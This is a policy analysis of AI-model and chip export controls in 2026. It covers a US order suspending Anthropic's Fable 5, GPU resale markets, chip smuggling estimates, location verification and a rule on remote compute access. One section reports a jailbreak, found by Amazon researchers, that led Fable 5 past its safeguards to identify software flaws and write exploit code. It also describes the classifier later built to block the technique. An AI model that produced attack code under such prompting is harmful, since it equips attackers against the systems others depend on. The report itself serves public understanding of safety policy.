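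| A product built on the API | The maker of the product | A check on each of the product's own users |
| An AI agent that serves several people | Whoever runs the agent | A decision on whose status counts |

Suppose a Boston software company sells a hospital a tool that summarises patient notes with Fable 5. When a Canadian nurse on a work visa uses the tool, the request reaches Anthropic with the software company's API key. Anthropic knows the software company, the software company knows the hospital, and the hospital knows the nurse, but her immigration status is in a personnel file separate from the login system. To comply with the order, the hospital would have had to connect the two, the software company would have had to label each request with the user's status, and Anthropic would have had to trust the label. Greenberg Traurig added that some customers' software moves to the newest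 model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing to.

Anthropic said Fable 5 had gone out to hundreds of millions of people, so even a small error rate in checking nationality would have affected many of them. If, for illustration, 70 million of 100 million users counted as foreign, a check that wrongly passed 0.1% of them would have let in 70,000 people, and each could have been an unlicensed export. If the same check failed to confirm 5% of the other 30 million, 1.5 million people entitled to use the model would have lost access. Letting in foreigners risked criminal penalties, while shutting out entitled users would only have annoyed customers, so a cautious lawyer would have advised switching the model off.

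The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which had few customers, all of them organisations that Anthropic had approved. Anthropic could have asked each one to keep foreign staff away from the model, and some might have managed this within days. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, raises the possibility that shutting down access also served a political purpose. But large technology companies employ many foreign engineers, as does Anthropic, which would have had to run the model without its own.

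A provider that expected such an order could prepare by accepting anonymous credentials that certify citizenship or permanent residence. Every company between the user and the model would still have to pass the proof along. A foreign intelligence service would need only one American willing to relay its requests, so the rule would mostly have kept out foreigners who were honest about who they were.

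### The dispute over the bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to Reddie, Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials.

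David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the administration's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks also said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also reported that the administration believed the company had not responded seriously.

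Anthropic gave a different account on the night of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given their evidence only verbally. The company considered the jailbreak narrow, exposing a few minor flaws, and warned that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

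Anthropic had a better argument after later tests. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code. If this is right, a Chinese military-intelligence officer lost nothing when Fable 5 became unavailable, because a Chinese company already offered him the same help.

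Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders who examined the evidence agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models did not share. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, another researcher who read the findings thought Amazon's team had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter calling for the restrictions to end. Critics also argued that the order took the best models away from defenders, in a statement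 quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

The government's defenders could reply that nobody knew on 12 June how far the jailbreak reached. Anthropic had spent two months explaining that the underlying model was too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". These points are a fair argument for a short pause while experts looked at the report, but a poor one for a rule about nationality, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as well. Export law probably appealed to the government because it could take effect overnight, and the nationality rule followed from using it.

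In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked how the Commerce Department had reached its decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to these models, whether Anthropic had been offered time to fix the problem, and what it would take for the department to lift the order.

### A filter for everyone instead of a check on foreigners

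Lutnick gave up the nationality rule in two steps. His letter of 26 June allowed the organisations on an attached list "and their foreign national employees" to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. Access again depended on the employer, as it had under Glasswing, so an Indian engineer at a listed company could now use the model even though an American at an unlisted one still could not in practice. But the Commerce Secretary now kept the list and could change it at will.

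Four days later he lifted the remaining restrictions. Citing his letter, Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

Anthropic says the fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic's account of the settlement includes no check of users' nationality.

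The filter checks requests the same way whether the user is in Ohio or Shanghai. But it flags more requests that are harmless during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 then hands these to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also still needs to know something about its users. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who kept trying would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts. Anthropic expects the answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker much. The company can also detect dozens of blocked attempts from one account and close it, and it stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks.

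Anthropic and its partners have since begun work on a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. In their draft, severity depends on how much ability the user gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have let the two sides argue about that score before the shutdown.

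### GPT-5.6 Sol and the trusted partners

On the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI began its own restricted release of its new GPT-5.6 models. It had shown officials the models in advance and, at their request, started with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. Roughly 20 customers got GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model. CAISI tested Sol while OpenAI's engineers travelled to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

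Accounts differ on how free OpenAI was to refuse. Fortune (2026) noted that the company described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The Associated Press wrote that the administration had approved the customers, and OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. When reporters learned that the wider release could go ahead, a White House official denied having cleared anything, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted." This may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market, which makes a request harder to decline.

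The phrase "trusted partners" comes from the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners, and would choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. It left its central term, "covered frontier model", for officials to define later (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

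By mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models early, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also includes another official denial that the White House approves releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

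A bank on the list gets a head start over its competitors as well as over attackers. In return, the government might ask partners for sensitive information and a continuing commitment to work with it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

Outsiders had trouble finding out how to get onto the government's list. The framework's 1 August deadline passed without an announcement. Officials settled it with the companies during August, for closed models only, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Models with public weights were exempt, so the government would review only models whose providers could still withdraw access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished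 in September. The same month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America, but its rules were unclear to people outside the administration. RUSI's questions about Anthropic's list therefore applied to the government's list too.

In the autumn, the testing centre that had examined Fable 5's safeguards was given a new name that included "superintelligence" and was asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Some critics feared that politics would influence its findings, while others hoped it would gain money and attention. On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies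 agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to the summary in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House statement set no date for publishing the criteria for trusted partners.

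## Reselling GPU hours and AI chips

In most of the cases so far, passing on access broke the provider's terms. But some companies that sell compute let customers resell it, and they run the marketplace for it.

### Why buyers want to resell

Cloud companies charge less for machines that customers reserve in advance. When Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its Reserved Instance Marketplace in September 2012, Amazon's chief technology officer wrote in *Expanding Flexibility* (All Things Distributed, 2012) that reservations could save up to 71% compared with paying by the hour. But he added that a business may need a different mix of machines as it changes. Customers may also finish a project early or move their work to another region, according to AWS's *Sell Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 in the Reserved Instance Marketplace*.

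Unused hours on a chip cannot be saved for later, and the customer usually still pays for them. Google Cloud customers who reserve GPUs for a future period must pay for the whole period even if the machines sit idle, according to the company's *Capacity overview*.

SF Compute, a San Francisco company, started as an AI laboratory that had bought too large a cluster of GPUs and had to sublet it or go out of business. It now runs an exchange where customers buy GPU hours and sell the ones they don't need.

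Suppose a firm reserves 1,000 GPUs for a year at $2 an hour, then finds it needs them for only eight months. It resells the other four months at $1.50 an hour. The prices are illustrative. A year has 8,760 hours, so the firm has bought 8.76 million GPU-hours and will use 5.84 million of them. The last column deducts a 12% fee, the rate AWS charges on its marketplace.

| | No resale | Resale, no fee | Resale, 12% fee |
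|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for the year | $17.52 million | $17.52 million | $17.52 million |
| Received from the buyer | $0 | $4.38 million | $3.85 million |
| Loss on the four months | $5.84 million | $1.46 million | $1.99 million |
| Net cost per GPU-hour used | $3.00 | $2.25 | $2.34 |

Resale without a fee cuts the loss by three quarters. The buyer also gains by paying less than the original price, and the chips are used for four months when they would otherwise have sat idle.

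Before fees, the firm recovers 25% of what it spent, which happens to match the average that SF Compute reported for its customers in September 2026. SF Compute gives the example of a customer whose price falls from $4.50 to $3.375 per GPU-hour. That calculation spreads the net cost over every hour the customer bought, including those it sold. By the same method, the firm in the table would pay $1.50 per hour, although each hour it used cost $2.25. SF Compute has an interest in reporting a high average, and the average does not show how much results vary between customers.

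Reselling also doesn't guarantee a good price. If demand for GPUs drops, many firms will want to sell at once. At a resale price of $0.50 an hour, the firm would lose $4.38 million on its four idle months.

### How two markets record a sale

On the AWS marketplace, the seller sets a price for the rest of the reservation, and AWS fills each order from the cheapest matching offer. According to AWS, only another AWS customer can buy, and the remaining term then moves to the buyer's account. If the seller keeps its machine running after the sale, it pays the full hourly rate.

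AWS therefore always has an account for the new holder. The buyer and seller learn much less about each other. The buyer sees the seller's legal name on its statement, and the seller gets the buyer's postcode and country for tax purposes.

AWS lets a customer resell at most $50,000 worth of reservations, or 5,000 reservations, over the lifetime of its account. The customer needs a US bank account and must have held a reservation for at least 30 days before selling it. On 15 January 2024, AWS stopped customers from reselling reservations they had bought at a special discount, according to Gil of CAST AI, which sells software for cutting cloud bills. CloudKeeper, another such vendor, says AWS's terms already banned this and that AWS began to enforce the ban because discounts were reaching customers who did not qualify for them.

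If that is right, AWS was protecting its prices. A seller can't easily charge one customer less than another if the first can resell to the second. The limits would make the marketplace nearly useless to the firm in the example. If it had paid for its whole reservation in advance, $50,000 would cover less than 1% of its loss. A customer that large would also probably have received a volume discount, which rules out resale.

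SF Compute's exchange handles much smaller amounts of compute. Each customer has a pool, a schedule of the hours it owns on each type of machine. According to SF Compute, a seller can offer any part of that schedule, such as a three-day holiday in the middle of a project, and buyers can take as little as one node (a server, typically with eight GPUs) for one minute. When a buyer accepts, the exchange removes the sold time from the seller's pool. If the seller then has more machines running than its pool covers, the exchange shuts some down, starting with those the seller marked as least important.

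### Transfer through a register

Both markets come close to transfer through a register, a design between identity-bound and transferable access. A holder may resell its access, but the provider must know and accept the new holder before the access moves. Some airlines similarly let passengers change the name on a ticket for a fee. Access resold this way does not count as transferable because the provider has to consent, but the holder can still get its money back.

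SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) require customers to complete its onboarding process and to get authorisation before reselling. Each person who uses a company's account must apply separately, and nobody may share a login. Customers also promise that they are not on US sanctions or export blacklists and are not acting for anyone who is.

The exchange vets buyers when they apply, so they don't have to wait for a new check before each trade. It can therefore identify every holder and still sell GPU time by the minute. The parties also don't have to reveal their plans to competitors. Under NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, which govern a service that matches customers with cloud companies, users register with a business email address but stay anonymous to each other while they negotiate.

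A register is only as reliable as the identity checks behind it. SF Compute gives no warranty about who its customers are. An accepted buyer can also let strangers use its machines, as resellers of Claude accounts did. The register mainly removes one motive for doing this in secret, since a customer with spare hours can sell them openly.

The operator of a resale marketplace can decide who may trade on it. AWS does not let customers of its Indian subsidiary sell on its marketplace, even if they have a US bank account. A provider could also refuse to let a competitor buy, or charge a fee that takes most of the seller's gain.

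This design suits compute because the operator can take hours from the seller when it gives them to the buyer, whereas a developer could not take back weights stored on a customer's disk.

### Futures that move no compute

A firm can also protect itself against a fall in GPU rents without transferring access to anyone. CME Group (2026), which runs large futures exchanges, planned to launch two contracts on 5 October, one for the rent of NVIDIA's H100 chip and one for the newer B200. According to its *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month, and the parties settle in cash rather than GPU time.

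The firm with four spare months could sell 4,000 of these contracts to cover its 2.92 million idle GPU-hours. If rents then fell from $1.50 to $1.00 per GPU-hour, it would get $1.46 million less for the hours but gain about the same on the contracts, provided the index moved with its resale price. No chips change hands under the contracts, so neither side needs to know who will use them. The firm would still have to find a buyer for the hours.

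The launch did not go ahead as planned. Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that the US futures regulator would not approve the contracts in time, and CME was still waiting on 23 October, according to Basar's *CME on Track for Record Year* (2026). Two other exchanges, ICE and Architect, were developing their own contracts, according to finanzen.at's *CME startet Compute-Futures* (2026).

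### Chips that reach barred buyers

A company that owns AI chips doesn't need an account to use them, and the chips work for anyone who installs them. If a Malaysian company sells 1,000 chips to a Chinese company, the world's total computing power stays the same. A smuggler has to buy and ship every chip.

Resellers can supply chips to buyers who are barred from having them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country through a distributor or a shell company, then relabel them and ship them on.

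Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. Its central estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing power for AI and 3% of the world's.

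Epoch estimated the total in two ways and combined the results by simulation. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting this down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected cases gave about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year and allowed for buyers who don't use a dealer, which gave about 700,000.

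The calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch used a central guess of 25%, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each known smuggled chip represents ten smuggled chips if the share is 10%, but only 1.25 if it is 80%.

The two other main public estimates come from Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the US think tank CNAS, and from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. CNAS announced the first in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). The table gives all the estimates in H100-equivalents, using Epoch's conversions.

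| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took its method of counting dealers from CNAS. Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons.

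In October 2026, NVIDIA called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's central estimate, but easier to reconcile with the low end of Epoch's range.

### The Super Micro case

About half of Epoch's known total comes from one prosecution. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. They allege that the defendants routed the orders through another company, which could not have stored or used so many machines, and that brokers took most of the servers to China. The indictment traces $510 million worth of servers to China, all in April and May 2025.

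Another 40% or so of the known total comes from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Megaspeed says it obeys export-control law and will cooperate with the US authorities. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Courts had not ruled on most of the allegations in Epoch's database when it published its estimate. In a smaller case, against Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

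In the Super Micro case, the buyer on the invoices was a real company that the seller could name. Someone would have had to check at the time of sale whether the buyer had a building and enough power for the servers, then go back later to count them. The Commerce Department's export bureau has few people for that work. CNAS (2025) found that the bureau's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew.

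The controls did make chips more expensive for buyers. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese laboratory with a fixed budget would get half to two thirds as many chips as it could have bought legally.

### What a location check proves

A chip that can sign messages can also help prove where it is. The method relies on the same kind of built-in key that a GPU uses for attestation:

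1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip is at most

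d ≤ 100 km × t.

If a chip replies over fibre to a landmark server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is no more than 300 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Slow equipment and indirect cables add to the delay, which can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. Radio travels about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time, which would still put a chip that replied in 3 milliseconds within 450 km of Singapore.

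The check works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Hanoi within 3 milliseconds could be in either country. A slow reply proves little, since the cause may be a busy network. A smuggler can also disconnect the chips or refuse to answer. The method is therefore better at confirming that honest owners still have their chips than at finding stolen ones, though an owner whose chips stop answering can expect an inspection.

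If someone extracted a GPU's private key, a computer in Malaysia could use it to sign responses as if it were that GPU, even if the GPU was in China. The TEE.fail attack on attestation showed that a chip's signature is less trustworthy when an adversary has physical access to the hardware.

A correct reply identifies the chip and limits where it can be, but doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Malaysia responds to the landmark in the same way whether a local university is using it or a Chinese company is renting it over the internet.

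### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to verify where the chips are, though not necessarily through signed replies. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed regular audits at the buyer's site or certificates from an American company that controls the chips. A later version from the House Rules Committee (2025) applied the requirement to transfers within a foreign country as well as to exports. This would be a step towards a chip register, because a resale within Malaysia would then also depend on knowing where the chips were.

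On 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, a House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

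In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, later said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could certainly comply, but had put nothing in writing. NVIDIA did not confirm this. Infobae also reported that the research centre CSET had found signed replies to be the cheapest of the bill's options.

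On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies which chips a company has and where they are, and the results are available for US government audits. NVIDIA also promised to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of these were B200s, they would provide only about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, based on Epoch's figures.

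### Privacy, kill switches and foreign trust

NVIDIA has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies on its page *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring anything that could hinder a chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could still build such a mechanism, and a later law could require one.

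The worry about later laws is reasonable. The bill would only let the government learn where a chip is, but Foster plans to propose next year that every advanced chip check for a valid licence before it connects. A smuggled chip might then stop working, and having a chip would no longer be enough to use it. But whoever issues the licences could also switch off the chips used by a hospital in an allied country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring several parties to approve any action against a chip when location checks can also be used for enforcement.

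The bill's supporters have a good reply to privacy concerns about customers' data, since the chip signs a random number and does not need to reveal what it is computing. But an inventory of a company's chips is also sensitive, because a competitor could use it to see how fast the company was growing and an attacker could use it to find the most important buildings.

Foreign customers may also prefer untracked chips from another country. Some industry groups have feared losing sales abroad, but companies that support the bill denied in a June 2026 letter that this would happen, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the checks would increase exports, because officials could approve sales to countries they now treat as smuggling routes. Baker and colleagues likewise see verification as a possible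 alternative to bans on whole countries.

This is a good argument for a buyer in Malaysia who would otherwise get no chips. It is less persuasive to a buyer in Germany, who can already get them and would take on a new obligation. Both would also have to trust the US government to keep using the system only to locate chips, and in June 2026 a US order against foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two of its models overnight.

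## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to compute

On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent on American AI chips outside the United States. These companies already needed a licence to buy such chips, wherever they operated. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that this requirement covered their foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered*, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026) noted that a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had added to confusion about what BIS was enforcing.

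A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy a rack of advanced servers without a licence, but it could rent the same servers from a nearby data centre. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that barred companies rented capacity in other countries, including some in Southeast Asia.

BIS had earlier advised that such rentals were not exports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that a company providing computing capacity does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. That is true, but a company that wants to train a model needs to use the chips and has little reason to care who owns them.

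The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had begun to close the gap through individual licences. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), made know-your-customer (KYC) checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of some licences. These conditions did not apply to data centres that had bought their chips without needing a licence.

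### Earlier attempts

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (October 2023), proposed that cloud companies identify customers who use more than a set amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would be updated as the technology changed, so that most customers stayed below it. Egan and Heim thought this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time.

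The same month, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and report those training runs. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

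The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled chips over a network. The House of Representatives passed it in September 2024, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026, and in November the law firm WilmerHale still described it as a proposal. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then, alone or as part of another bill.

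The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported the bill, but in November it issued the rule without new legislation. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

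### What triggers the licence

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for the chips and not directly for renting out their computing power. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. A significant volume is anything above 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of computing power. The foreign companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

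The control covers computing power supplied "to or for" these companies, directly or indirectly. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this includes computing power supplied to a customer who trains a model for one of them. If a laboratory in Singapore rents 800 H100s to build a model for a company in Beijing, the data centre is over the threshold even though its customer is Singaporean.

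A data centre can also need a licence for chips it already has. Export law treats a change in how an item is used within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even to someone who was not a party to the original sale. The control also covers chips built into a foreign-made server.

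BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not ban large rentals outright. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social network users. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

### How many chips make 12 million

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives

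1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

A customer with 757 H100s is just below the threshold, and one more chip takes it over. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives a rounder figure of 750. NVIDIA's newer B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 36,000. A customer can therefore stay below the threshold with up to 333 B200s, which fit in 42 eight-chip servers with room to spare.

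TPP overstates the advantage of the newest Blackwell chip, the B300, for training. The B300 can do about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 60,000, so 200 of them reach the limit. But it is hardly faster than the B200 at the 8-bit calculations that developers use in training. A customer at the limit that moved from B200s to B300s for training would have to give up about 40% of its chips for little extra speed per chip. As long as the threshold stays at 12 million, each faster generation will reduce the number of chips a customer can rent, but not the total computing power.

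DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that calculates at the same speed. The same work would take 757 H100s about five months. The largest models need far more computation. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that, which is typical, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The rule therefore allows enough compute at one site to train a capable small model, but not a frontier model.

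The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set a higher limit. It would have let an ordinary buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. The two limits are only loosely comparable, because the Biden limit applied to purchases in a year and the new one applies to computing power that restricted companies can use.

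### The duty to ask

The licence depends on what the supplier knows, which could reward a supplier for not asking. Export law therefore defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and infers knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts. The new rule also requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries.

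National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects a supplier to get and keep records of the data centre's own KYC checks. The supplier must also warn the data centre that a later change to a restricted use needs authorisation.

Lawyers differ on what happens if a data centre refuses to answer. Katten tells clients that the exporter is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. National Law Review calls the refusal a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. On the second reading, the exporter might still resolve it another way, perhaps with an independent audit. On either reading, shipping the chips without further checks would be reckless.

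Finding out who uses the chips may take several steps. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia leases 1,000 B200s to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents them to 40 customers. One customer, a design firm that belongs to a group in Shenzhen, uses 350 chips, or 12.6 million TPP. The chip supplier knows the data centre's operator, and the operator knows the cloud company, but only the cloud company knows the design firm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the right to this information.

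This chain resembles the one between Anthropic and the Canadian nurse who used Fable 5 through her hospital's software, but the new rule is easier to comply with. The operator has to identify only the companies that might use hundreds of chips, not every individual user. Companies also change headquarters less often than they change staff.

### Existing customers and five more countries

Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so an application still pending on that date may not be enough. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". Tom's Hardware wrote in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that all the new requirements would start after 90 days, but new transactions have had to comply since 19 November. BIS is taking comments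 until 19 January, but this does not delay the rule.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which existing arrangements get the 90 days. For example, a customer might have signed a contract for 1,000 chips in October but received only 200 by the deadline. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier deployments. An operator that relied on the old advice about cloud services has good reason to worry about those claims, because applying for a licence means telling BIS what it has been doing.

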